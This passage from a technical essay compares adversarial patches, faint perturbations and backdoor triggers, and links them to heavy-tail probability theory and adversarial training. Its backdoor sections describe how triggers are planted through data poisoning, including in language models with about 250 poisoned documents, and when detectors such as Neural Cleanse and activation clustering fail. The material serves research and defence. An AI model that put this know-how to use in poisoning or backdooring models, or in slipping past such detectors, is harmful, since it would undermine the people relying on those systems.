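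The comparison isn't quite fair, because Fort used the model's gradient to optimise the perturbation but simply wrote the word on the sticker. The perturbation could also change the sticker's pixels, so it might have worked partly by making the word unreadable to CLIP. The result still shows that a strong, legible signal does not protect an image from many faint, coordinated changes.

### Patches that people don't notice

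Dutta and Zhang designed inconspicuous patches that stay within one region of the photograph and blend into it. Their method, IAP, finds a region that strongly affects the network's output and has enough texture to hide changes, then mostly varies the brightness of the pixels while keeping their colour. It makes a new patch for each photograph, so it lacks the main advantage of Brown and colleagues' patches, which can be reused across photographs.

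The patch attack IAP made four networks, two convolutional and two transformers, classify ImageNet photographs as "toaster" 99.1% to 99.6% of the time. Its patches were 84 × 84 pixels, or 14% of the image. Dutta and Zhang compared it with PGD confined to a patch of the same size and limited to changing each coordinate by at most 16/255. PGD succeeded 96.5% to 98.8% of the time on three of the networks and 70.5% on the fourth.

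The restricted PGD patch alters 21,168 coordinates, and its total change is at most about 1,330, less than a third of the total for changes of 8/255 over the whole image. Like a bright sticker, it is localized and has edges, but it otherwise differs in almost every way, because each of its changes is small and their effect depends on coordination.

Dutta and Zhang also showed pairs of original and altered images to 28 people with a background in machine learning. The participants identified the altered image 94.5% of the time for the restricted PGD patches but only 4.2% of the time for IAP. PGD had the stricter L∞ limit, yet its changes were far easier to see than those made by IAP, which has no fixed limit on how much a pixel can change. People seem to notice where a change falls and whether it suits its surroundings at least as much as how much it alters any one pixel.

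It is less clear what these hidden patches do inside the network. Dutta and Zhang used Grad-CAM, which maps the parts of an image that support a class. In about 70% of the samples, the strongest point on the map lay outside the patch. For a network that ends with an average and a weighted sum, as ResNet-50 does, the map shows how much each position on the final grid adds to the class score. That makes the map a better test than the corrections Karmon and colleagues looked at, and the result suggests that a hidden patch usually doesn't change the prediction by creating one overwhelming spot. But each position on the grid responds to a large area of the photograph, so the patch may still cause a peak outside it.

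## Backdoor triggers

A backdoor trigger relies on a weakness that the attacker created by tampering with the network's training. The pattern may have had almost no effect before the tampering. Patches and faint perturbations, including universal ones, exploit weaknesses that ordinary training left in the network.

### Nine dark pixels

A linear classifier shows how training can add a sensitivity without changing much else about the model. Suppose the classifier separates handwritten 3s from 7s, and a positive score means "7". In genuine digits, nine pixels in the bottom right corner are always 0. The attacker takes some 3s, sets those nine pixels to 1, labels the images "7" and adds them to the training data.

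Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the value of its pixel:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial s}\,x_i$$

Here J is the loss, s is the score and η sets the size of the step. For an unaltered digit, $x_i$ is 0 at the nine pixels, so their weights don't move. For an altered 3, $x_i$ is 1 and the score is too low, so all nine weights rise by the same amount. If each weight starts at zero and reaches 0.56, lighting the nine pixels raises the score by 9 × 0.56, or about 5. A 3 that scored −3 then scores +2, and the model classifies it as a 7.

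When the nine pixels are dark, they contribute exactly zero to the score, so their new weights can't affect accuracy on genuine digits. The altered 3s also push the other weights slightly the wrong way, but a few altered 3s make little difference. Without the tampering, the nine pixels would be nearly useless to an attacker. With random weights like those in the earlier example, scaled for 784 pixels, they could shift the score by only about 0.26, even if all nine weights had the right sign.

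### Digits and traffic signs

In their digit experiments, Gu and colleagues used two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. They put each in the bottom right corner of the image, after checking that that corner was always dark in genuine images. They planted both backdoors in a standard convolutional network.

In one version of the attack, the trigger made the network read every digit as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0. For traffic signs, the triggers were three stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note, that made the network read stop signs as speed limit signs.

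| Trigger | Accuracy of an honest network, no trigger | Accuracy of the backdoored network, no trigger | Triggered images given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright pixels on digits | 99.50% | 99.52% | 99.44% |
| Yellow square on signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb on signs | 90.0% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower on signs | 90.0% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The yellow square also worked outside the dataset. Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

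A control shows that the tampering caused the sensitivity. The yellow square lowered an honestly trained network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, but a network trained to give a random wrong label whenever the square appeared was 1.3% accurate on signs with the square.

A linear classifier can't be made to carry out the digit attack. In a linear classifier, the trigger adds a fixed amount to each class's score, whatever the digit. To turn every digit into the next, that amount would have to be larger for 1 than for 0, larger for 2 than for 1, and so on up to 9, then larger for 0 than for 9, which is impossible. So the trigger must change how the network uses the evidence about the digit, rather than simply counting as strong evidence for one class.

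Gu and colleagues also found that some first-layer filters in the digit networks seemed to detect only the trigger. The traffic sign networks had no such filters, perhaps because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles. But three groups of neurons in their last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present.

These neurons remained when Gu and colleagues retrained the later layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the sticker. Multiplying the trigger neurons' input weights by 20 before retraining lowered these figures to 68.3% and 45.1%. Since strengthening the neurons strengthened the attack, they probably cause the trigger's effect rather than just being active at the same time.

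### An outlier direction in the features

If a trigger produces one strong signal inside the network, a defender may be able to find the trigger without knowing what it looks like. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) starts from the idea that training should amplify the trigger's signal, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label.

Their method trains a network on the suspect data and takes the values in one of its later layers for every image with a given label. It then finds the direction in which these values vary most. If h is the list of values for one image, μ is the average for the class and v is that direction (with length 1), the image's outlier score is

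$$\big((h-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

This works if the poisoned images lie far enough from the clean ones. Let α be the poisoned share of the class, and let Δ be the difference between the average values of poisoned and clean images. Mixing the two groups adds a variance of α(1 − α)‖Δ‖² along Δ. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if

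$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\alpha}$$

where σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. With 5% poisoned images, the averages have to be about 11 standard deviations apart. This is a sufficient condition, and the constants are not tight.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, with triggers that were a single pixel or a small X or L. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The singular values of a class measure how much its images vary along each main direction. When they added images of cars with a trigger to the class "cat", the largest singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. Most of the extra variation therefore lay along one direction.

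In nearly all the tests, the method left ten or fewer poisoned images, and the trigger worked on the retrained network about as rarely as on a network never trained on it. In the worst case, 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained. Before retraining, that trigger had also worked least often, 74.2% of the time, so a trigger that the network learns weakly may leave a weaker trace. The remaining images were still too few to restore the backdoor, and the trigger worked only 2.0% of the time after retraining.

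The same calculation failed on raw pixels because a one-pixel trigger is tiny compared with the normal variation between photographs. The trigger becomes an outlier only after the network has amplified it. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses spectral analysis and likewise describes the trigger as creating a dominant outlier direction.

### Two clusters with the same label

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) looks for a separate group of images instead of a single direction. The method takes the values in the last hidden layer, compresses them to ten numbers per image and splits each class into two clusters. In a poisoned class, one cluster should contain the genuine images and the other the poisoned ones.

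When 10% of each digit class was poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned images from clean ones with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels in the same way was only 58.6% accurate. The method also found every poisoned example among traffic signs and among movie reviews, where the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse" at the end of the review.

The clustering algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. One test is the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones, so the ranges overlap. Chen and colleagues got better results from a slower test, in which they trained a new network without the suspect cluster and then used it to classify the images in that cluster. The new network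 mostly assigned poisoned images to their original class and genuine images to the class they were already labeled with.

Subtler triggers can make the clustering fail. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean images don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel in CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues' tests included single-pixel triggers, so the direction of greatest variation may reveal a difference that clustering misses.

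It isn't clear how much of the separation comes from the trigger. The poisoned images in both papers had false labels, so a poisoned stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign still looked like a stop sign and would have differed from genuine speed limit signs even without the trigger. Chen and colleagues found that poisoned digits lay close to genuine digits of their original class, and they think this helps explain the method's success. Part of the trace may therefore come from the false label rather than the trigger.

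### Looking for an unusually easy target

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, need only the finished network and some clean images. A trigger gives the network a shortcut to the attacker's class, so turning every image into that class should take an unusually small change. For each class in turn, they search for the smallest pattern that does this. Each pixel of the altered image is

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,T$$

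where T is the pattern's colour at that pixel and m, between 0 and 1, is how much of the original the pattern covers. The search minimises the loss for the chosen class plus a penalty on the total of all the m values. If m is always 0 or 1, this total is the number of pixels covered.

The result is much like a universal patch for every class. A clean network has such patches too, but none should be far smaller than the rest. Wang and colleagues measure how far each patch's size is from the median, relative to the typical spread, and flag a class if its patch is smaller than the median and this index exceeds 2. The index was above 3 in each of six backdoored networks, which covered digits, traffic signs and faces, and below 2 in the matching clean networks. In one face recognition network with 1,283 classes, the method falsely flagged 23 classes along with the real target.

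The search often recovered patterns smaller than the original triggers. For one face network, the attacker's trigger covered 576 pixels, while the recovered pattern covered the equivalent of 171. This is partly because the search penalizes larger patterns, but the network may also have learned only part of the trigger.

Wang and colleagues also measured how concentrated the trigger's effect was. They ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much the trigger changed their activity, and the attack still worked when they kept the top 1% and set the rest to zero. But to disable the trigger in the traffic sign network, they had to remove about 30% of the neurons, because the attack could work even without the most affected ones. The trigger is therefore "one signal" in the sense that its effect is strong, but that effect is spread across many neurons.

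The search fails when the infected class no longer stands out. On 32 × 32 traffic signs, a square trigger larger than 14 × 14 pixels went undetected because the pattern needed for the infected class was as large as those for the others. Infecting more than eight of the 43 classes also hid the backdoor, since small patterns were no longer unusual. The search also assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that searches of this kind miss triggers such as a change in the image's style.

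### Planted or found?

Planting a sensitivity and finding one can overlap. Two of the face networks in these tests came from an earlier attack by other researchers that did both. The researchers first searched for a pattern that strongly activated chosen neurons, then retrained the network to connect those neurons with the target class. The patterns recovered from these networks were six to eleven times smaller than the original triggers and looked quite different, so the retraining had made the networks sensitive to more patterns than the one intended.

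*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes patterns that act like triggers in unpoisoned networks. Activation clustering could not distinguish sets of images containing these patterns from clean sets, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than those with the patterns. The separate cluster therefore seems to result from poisoned training rather than from the trigger-like effect itself.

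### Triggers spread over the whole image

The linear example also works for a faint trigger that covers the whole image. Take a classifier with 3,072 input coordinates and a random pattern that raises or lowers each one by 0.05. If poisoned training gives every coordinate a weight of 0.0326 with the same sign as the pattern, adding the pattern raises the score by

$$3{,}072 \times 0.05 \times 0.0326 \approx 5$$

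which is the same shift as from the nine bright pixels. The contributions don't cancel as they usually do with random noise, because training has lined up the weights with this particular pattern. The attacker pays a small price. Clean images do use these coordinates, so the new weights typically move their scores by about 0.9 (for an average brightness near 0.5), whereas the weights on the dark corner pixels had no effect on them at all.

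*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) was an early demonstration that deep networks can learn triggers blended into entire photographs, in this case of faces. The two triggers were a picture of Hello Kitty and random noise. At a blend of 0.2, each pixel is 20% pattern and 80% photograph. The researchers added poisoned photographs to the training data of a network that recognises 1,283 people, and often used a stronger blend in the attack than in training.

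| Pattern | Blend in training | Poisoned photographs | Success at a blend of 0.1 | At 0.2 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 37.3% | 83.0% | not reported |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 577 | 93.0% | 99.9% | not reported |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 115 | 1.8% | 53.7% | 97.4% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 577 | 6.8% | 75.0% | 99.97% |

A blend of 0.02 changes each coordinate by at most 5/255, less than the usual limit for adversarial examples. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed above 97% in all four cases, compared with 97.8% for a clean network.

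The networks seem to have learned each pattern as a single feature. The attack's success rate rose steadily as the pattern was blended in more strongly, and kept rising well beyond the strength used in training. The networks always gave the attacker's label to the pattern with no face behind it, and other patterns never triggered the backdoor. These results cover only the networks' behaviour, so we can't tell from them how many neurons represent the feature.

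Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, used even simpler patterns and left every label correct. For digits, they added a faint ramp that brightens from left to right, reaching 30/255 at the right edge. They added it only to training images of the target digit, so that the network would associate the ramp with that digit.

A backdoor is harder to teach when the poisoned images keep their correct labels, because the network can already recognise the digit from its shape and relies less on the ramp. When 20% of the target digit's images contained the ramp, adding it to other digits made the network classify them as the target 77% of the time when the target was "2", but only 23% when it was "4". With 40% poisoned and a ramp twice as strong in the attack, the success rate ranged from 86% to 99% across four target digits, and accuracy on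 clean digits stayed above 97%. Attacks with false labels can succeed with 1% to 4% of the images poisoned.

A faint ramp is easy to detect against the nearly uniform dark background of a digit. It worked badly on traffic signs, which are full of texture, so Barni and colleagues used faint vertical stripes instead, which often had to be fairly strong to work. The best place to hide a trigger seems to be a direction in which clean images vary little, as was the case with the corner pixels, because the trigger can then be weak in absolute terms and still stand out.

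*WaNet* (2021) uses a small, smooth warp as its trigger instead of an added pattern. The warp shifts parts of every image slightly in the same way, but the resulting pixel changes differ from one image to the next. In an early version, the networks learned to detect tiny pixel artefacts left by the warping instead of the warp itself. An attacker who chooses the training examples can't be sure which of their common properties the network will use.

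The paper claims that no existing defence could recognise the attack. That fits the design of Neural Cleanse, which searches for fixed patterns, not movements. Faint blended patterns may also escape, because Neural Cleanse looks for a small change concentrated in the input, and a spread-out trigger may be concentrated only inside the network. A blend of 0.2 over a 32 × 32 image has a total m of about 205, slightly more than the 14 × 14 square at which detection of traffic sign triggers began to fail, though the search might still find a smaller part of the pattern that works.

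### Triggers in language models

In a language model, the trigger can be a short phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights and biases). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor at every size, although the largest training set, at 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), was over 40 times as large as the smallest. Earlier work usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

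The linear example suggests one possible reason. Genuine digits never light the corner pixels, so adding more of them to the training set doesn't reduce the weights there. If ordinary text almost never includes the trigger phrase, adding more of it may also do little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model.

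Three papers from 2026 examine how models represent a trigger internally. All three study Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless triggers. A few Latin words make the model switch from English to another language.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) uses activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of the model into another to see which ones change the output. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the trigger's representation formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. The paper also examined attention heads, the units that move information between words. It compared the heads that respond to the trigger with those that normally represent the output language. It concludes that the trigger uses the model's existing components for choosing a language instead of creating isolated,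 abnormal features. A defence that looks for abnormal activity might therefore find nothing.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) seems to disagree. It follows a nine-token Latin trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model and concludes that the trigger's signal travels along directions separate from those the model normally uses to represent language, so a defence that looked for signs of French in the middle layers would miss it.

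Both findings could be right if the network processes the trigger separately in its middle layers, then produces French with its ordinary components in later layers. That would resemble the traffic sign networks, in which a few dedicated neurons detected the sticker and the normal output layers produced the label. However, the studies use different methods, and neither result establishes that the whole process works this way.

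*LLM Forensics* (2026) looks for the trigger with sparse autoencoders and tests whether the directions they find affect the output. It assumes that a rare trigger may occupy a few sparse directions that simpler methods miss. It also reports that the released models did not respond reliably to the triggers in early tests, possibly because their training data contained very few examples. The number of examples needed may hardly grow with model size, but there still seems to be a minimum.

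## The same two patterns in the theory of rare events

Probability theory has a similar contrast. When a sum of independent random terms is unusually large, the most likely explanation is either many small contributions or one large one.

In *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, Wierman describes a class of 50 students. If their heights add up to about 300 feet, many of them are probably a little over six feet tall. If their Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000, one student is probably a celebrity with about a million. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, call the first pattern the conspiracy principle and the second the catastrophe principle, which has a stronger version called the principle of a single big jump. Earthquake deaths follow the second pattern. A single earthquake in Haiti caused about 316,000 of the roughly 320,000 earthquake deaths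 in 2010.

### Light and heavy tails

Which pattern appears depends on how fast the probability of exceeding t falls as t grows. For a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, it falls at least as fast as some exponential curve. For a heavy-tailed one, it falls more slowly than any exponential. Nair and colleagues take n independent terms that are never negative and have the same distribution, and compare two probabilities:

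$$\frac{\Pr(\max(X_1,\dots,X_n)>t)}{\Pr(X_1+\dots+X_n>t)}$$

This ratio is the chance that a single term exceeds t on its own, given that the sum does. As t grows, it approaches 1 under the catastrophe principle and 0 under the conspiracy principle. The common light-tailed distributions all follow the conspiracy principle, and almost all the common heavy-tailed ones follow the catastrophe principle, though both classes have contrived exceptions.

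A distribution is called subexponential if, for every n of 2 or more,

$$\Pr(X_1+\dots+X_n>t)\sim n\Pr(X_1>t)$$

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as t grows. For large t, the right-hand side is also roughly the chance that at least one term exceeds t, so this is the catastrophe principle in another form.

A sum of two terms is enough to show the difference. Suppose each term follows a Weibull distribution with an average of 1, so that it exceeds x with probability $e^{-(x/\lambda)^\alpha}$. The sum can reach 10 if one particular term exceeds 10, or if both exceed 5.

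| Distribution | One particular term exceeds 10 | Both terms exceed 5 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 (heavy-tailed) | 1.1% | 0.18% |
| α = 2 (light-tailed) | about 8 × 10⁻³⁵ | about 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The reason is that multiplying the two probabilities adds the exponents, and a smaller sum here means a higher probability. For α = 2, one value of 10 gives 10² = 100, while two values of 5 give 5² + 5² = 50, so the two smaller values are more likely. For α = 0.5, the sums are 3.2 and 4.5, so one large value is more likely. The same kind of sum appears in the formula for $L_p$ size, with p in place of α.

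The exponential distribution (α = 1) is a borderline case. The chance that one of the two terms exceeds t on its own, given that the sum does, is about 2/(1 + t), or 18% for t = 10 and 2% for t = 100. The distribution therefore follows the conspiracy principle, but the terms need not contribute equally, since every way of dividing a given sum between them is equally likely.

### Gaussian noise and the smallest attack

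If we add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of an image, the noise z shifts a linear classifier's score by w·z. This is a sum of light-tailed terms, so we would expect a large shift to be a conspiracy, in which many terms each contribute a little.

For normal noise, we can work out exactly what the conspiracy looks like. Split z into a part along w and a part at right angles to it. The two parts are independent. Knowing that the shift was t fixes the first part but gives no information about the second, which still averages zero. The average noise, given a shift of t, is therefore

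$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid w\cdot z=t]=\frac{t\,w}{\|w\|^2}$$

This is exactly the smallest change, by L2 length, that shifts the score by t. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the same change as projecting the image straight onto the decision boundary. The match between the two is derived from standard facts about the normal distribution, not taken from the work on heavy tails or on attacks.

Suppose there are 3,072 coordinates, as in a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight is 1/√3,072. Then w has length 1, and the standard deviation of the shift is σ. The chance of a shift of 5σ or more is about 3 in 10 million. When the shift is 5σ, each coordinate has moved by an average of only 5σ/√3,072, or about 0.09σ, in the direction that raises the score. About 53.6% of the coordinates have moved in that direction, which is about 110 more than the usual 50%.

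The match holds for the average noise, not for individual samples. A noisy image that shifts the score by 5σ is about 55σ from the original, because most of its noise is perpendicular to w. This also explains the √d gap between random noise and the smallest attack.

Other light-tailed noise behaves similarly. By Cramér's theorem, the chance that n light-tailed terms average more than a, where a is above their mean, falls exponentially with n. In Nair and colleagues' proof, each term behaves during the rare event as if it came from a "twisted" distribution with mean a. This distribution is made by multiplying the original probability of each value x by $e^{sx}$, with s chosen to make the mean a, and rescaling the result. Twisting a normal distribution moves its mean without changing its spread, and in the example above the mean moves by 0.09σ.

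### Errors in noise predict nearby errors

If a linear classifier makes errors under noise, the error rate determines how far away the boundary is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, write the distance as

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where μ is the error rate and Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹ is −2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1 implies an error at a distance of 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 image the noise itself has a typical length of 5.54, more than 20 times as long.

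Ford and colleagues tested whether deep networks follow this formula. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They did this for ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images. Most results were close to the prediction for a linear classifier. The network trained on attacked images differed most, and the nearest errors found for it were farther away than predicted.

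The formula fits medians over groups of 50 images well but individual images less closely. For one CIFAR-10 image, the predicted distance was 0.081 and PGD found an error at 0.159. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the formula predicted that the nearest "miniature poodle" error would be 0.246 away, and PGD found one at 0.189. PGD can miss closer errors, so the measured distances are upper limits on the distance to the nearest error.

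In two-dimensional slices through these images, the error found with noise and the error found with PGD were in the same connected region, which looked like one side of a nearly straight boundary. This is further evidence against the early idea that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets, although in some other slices the two errors belonged to different classes.

Ford and colleagues came close to testing the conditional average directly with one CIFAR-10 image, which the network misclassified about 1.7% of the time under noise with σ = 0.05. The noisy copies were typically about 2.8 away from the original. When the researchers averaged many of the misclassified copies, the network also misclassified the average, which was 0.33 away from the original. The nearest error that PGD found was 0.12 away.

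We would expect this if the misclassified copies shared a small component and the rest of their noise cancelled. If the boundary is flat, the calculated distance for an average over unlimited errors is about 0.12. The extra distance could be noise that had not cancelled, since an average over 80 errors would leave about 0.31 of it. But this is a single image, so it illustrates the derivation more than it confirms it.

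A second result holds for a boundary of any shape, but it concerns noisy images rather than the original. If the error rate under normal noise is μ, below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Ford and colleagues derive this from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which also implies that, at a given error rate, a flat boundary keeps noisy images as far from errors as possible. The networks they tested were already close to this limit, so moving errors much farther from the noisy images would require a lower error rate. Keeping errors at least 5 away under noise with σ = 0.6 would require an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

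A network whose response is far from linear can resist small perturbations of clean images and still do poorly under noise. A digit classifier trained on adversarial examples resisted small perturbations, but it classified only 78.2% of digits correctly under noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to round pixels to black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

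Ford and colleagues also found that training on Gaussian noise moderately improved resistance to attack, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random changes of ±ε hardly helped. The strength of the noise may explain the difference. Noise with σ = 0.4 typically shifts a linear score as much as an aligned change of L2 length 0.4 does, so training on it exposes the network to shifts as large as an attacker's. Random changes of ±ε, which are no larger than the attacker's changes, cause much smaller shifts.

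The paper's title is a little too strong. The error rate in noise predicts how close adversarial examples are, but it doesn't explain why networks make errors in noise at all. Useful but fragile features, overfitting and interference are all still possible explanations.

### When one coordinate does the work

The same linear classifier can fail in a different way when the noise is heavy-tailed. Suppose the standard deviation is still σ, but the chance of a coordinate moving by more than x falls like 1/x³ for large x, as in Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

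Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2023), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, cite a formula that adds two probabilities for cases like this. The first is the normal-curve probability of many terms producing the total together. The second is n times the chance that one term is that large by itself. Applying the formula to the classifier with 3,072 equal weights gives these approximate chances:

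| Shift in the score | From many small changes | From one huge change |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 1 in 740 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 3.8σ | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 5σ | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 33,000 |

A shift of 5σ is now about 100 times as likely as it was with normal noise, and about 99% of the time one coordinate causes it. That coordinate has to move by about 277σ, while the other 3,071 behave as usual. But most shifts of 3σ are still conspiracies, so heavy tails produce a single big jump only when the total is extreme enough. (If the chance falls like 1/xᵃ with a below 2, Berger and colleagues explain, large deviations always come from a single jump.)

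But a pixel can't move by 277σ. If σ is 0.1, its full range is only 10σ, so shifting the score by 5σ with as few coordinates as possible would take 28 of them, each moving by its full range. That is far less likely than a conspiracy. The twisted distribution raises the average movement by 0.09σ by multiplying the probability of each movement x by about $e^{0.09x/\sigma}$. This factor is only about 2.5 even at the limit of 10σ, so no coordinate stands out.

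Capping heavy-tailed noise thus brings back the conspiracy pattern. A single big jump requires one coordinate that can shift the score a long way by itself, either because it has a very large weight or because its value has no upper limit. An internal feature after a ReLU has no upper limit, so a single big jump is more plausible there than among the pixels.

### A few big jumps

Between one jump and thousands of small changes, there are cases in which a few terms do the work. *The fewest-big-jumps principle and an application to random graphs*, by Kerriou and Mörters (2022), considers heavy-tailed terms with a cap that grows in proportion to the number of terms. If the sum exceeds its usual value by 2.5 times the cap, then almost certainly exactly three terms are very large and the rest are ordinary. SparseFool produces a similar pattern when it pushes the most heavily weighted pixels to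 their limits, one after another. (The resemblance is only in the pattern, because SparseFool chooses its pixels deliberately.)

Several jumps can also occur without a cap if several sums have to be large at once. Gantert, Prochno and Tuchel (2026), in *Large deviations for sums of multivariate stretched-exponential random variables*, study sums of lists of k numbers with tails similar to the heavy-tailed Weibull distribution. They show that when all k totals are unusually large, at most k of the lists typically account for this. By analogy, making "toaster" beat nine other classes requires closing nine gaps between logits, which under heavy-tailed noise might take up to nine large changes, or just one that closes them all.

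Kerriou and Mörters also give an example in which the pattern depends on how one counts. In their random network, each point sends arrows to all the points within some distance of it, and these distances are heavy-tailed. When the network has far more arrows than usual, a few points send out enormous numbers of them, but no point receives more than a tiny share of the total. The same surplus is therefore concentrated when counted by sender and spread out when counted by receiver, much as a perturbation can be spread over the pixels but concentrated in an internal feature.

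What counts as one jump may also depend on how we describe the process. In *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling*, Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni (2019) extend the principle to particles that move along continuous paths, where every step is infinitesimal. They still identify big jumps by dividing the path at the points where it crosses a chosen level. Whether a patch counts as one signal likewise depends on how we group its pixels.

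### Sampling and searching

An attacker searches for a perturbation instead of waiting for noise to produce one, so the perturbation's probability is irrelevant to the attack. But when the noise is Gaussian, the shortest change that shifts the score by t is also the most probable noise that does so, because longer noise vectors are less probable.

The same reasoning covers other kinds of noise. If the probability density of the noise is proportional to

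$$e^{-c\,(|z_1|^p+\dots+|z_n|^p)}$$

for some positive c, then the most probable noise with a given effect is the change with the smallest $L_p$ size. The pattern depends on p just as it does under the size limits on an attack, and for p below 1 all the change falls on the coordinate with the largest weight. Uniform noise between −ε and ε corresponds to an L∞ limit.

The size limit helps determine whether an attack is spread out or concentrated, as the noise distribution does for random errors. An L∞ limit of 8/255 favours spread-out attacks whether or not anything in the images or the network is light-tailed. The spread of these attacks is therefore not evidence of a conspiracy in the probabilistic sense, nor is a conspicuous patch evidence of heavy tails.

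Correlated noise changes the match too. If the noise in different pixels has a covariance matrix Σ, the average noise given a shift of t is

$$\frac{t\,\Sigma w}{w^{\top}\Sigma w}$$

If neighbouring pixels tend to change together, this average is a smoothed version of the weights and is generally no longer the shortest change. The derivation, like the formula that Ford and colleagues tested, applies to noise that is independent across pixels and equally strong in each.

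## Does a defence against one kind work against the other?

Defences against faint perturbations often fail against patches, and vice versa. We would expect this if the two attacks fool a network by different means. But every defence relies on an assumption about which changes an attacker can make, and it may fail only because the other attack breaks that assumption.

### Training on faint changes

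The standard defence against faint perturbations is adversarial training. An attack such as PGD alters the training images, and the software then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered versions. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, write the goal as

$$\min_\theta \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i)$$

where θ stands for the weights. The attacker chooses each perturbation to raise the loss L, and the trainer chooses the weights to lower it.

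The harm a small L∞ attack can do depends on the sum of the absolute values in the input gradient, just as it depends on the sum of the absolute weights in a linear classifier. L∞ training therefore limits that sum, but it doesn't control how the sum is distributed across the inputs. The harm from an L1 attack depends on the largest absolute value in the gradient, so training against L1 changes has to keep that value small instead.

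Suppose one network's output changes at a rate of 0.001 with each of 3,072 input coordinates, while another's changes at a rate of 0.1 with each of ten coordinates and is unaffected by the rest. Changing every coordinate by 8/255 can shift the first network's output by 0.096 and the second's by only 0.031. Raising only those ten coordinates from 0 to 1 shifts the first by 0.01 and the second by 1. Adversarial training against L∞ changes therefore favours the second network, even though it is 100 times as sensitive to the concentrated change.

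Adversarial training has improved a lot against the attack it is meant for. These figures come from the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10 as of April 2026, with a limit of 8/255.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Early PGD training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best entry trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. Robust accuracy is lower on harder tasks, and the highest that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-100 is 42.66%. All these figures are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them. One CIFAR-10 network scored 75.28% under the standard set of attacks, but an attack adapted to its design reduced that to 73.10%.

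L∞ adversarial training helps much less against changes to a few pixels. When Modas and colleagues used SparseFool to attack a network trained this way, the share of pixels they had to change rose only slightly, to 2.44%. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) reports that adversarial training alone fails against few-pixel attacks on handwritten digits and CIFAR images.

Patches probably get past this defence too, since a 50 × 50 patch could shift the linear score in the earlier example about 80% as far as a faint change to the whole image. A well-placed patch can shift the score further if training has concentrated the gradient in fewer places.

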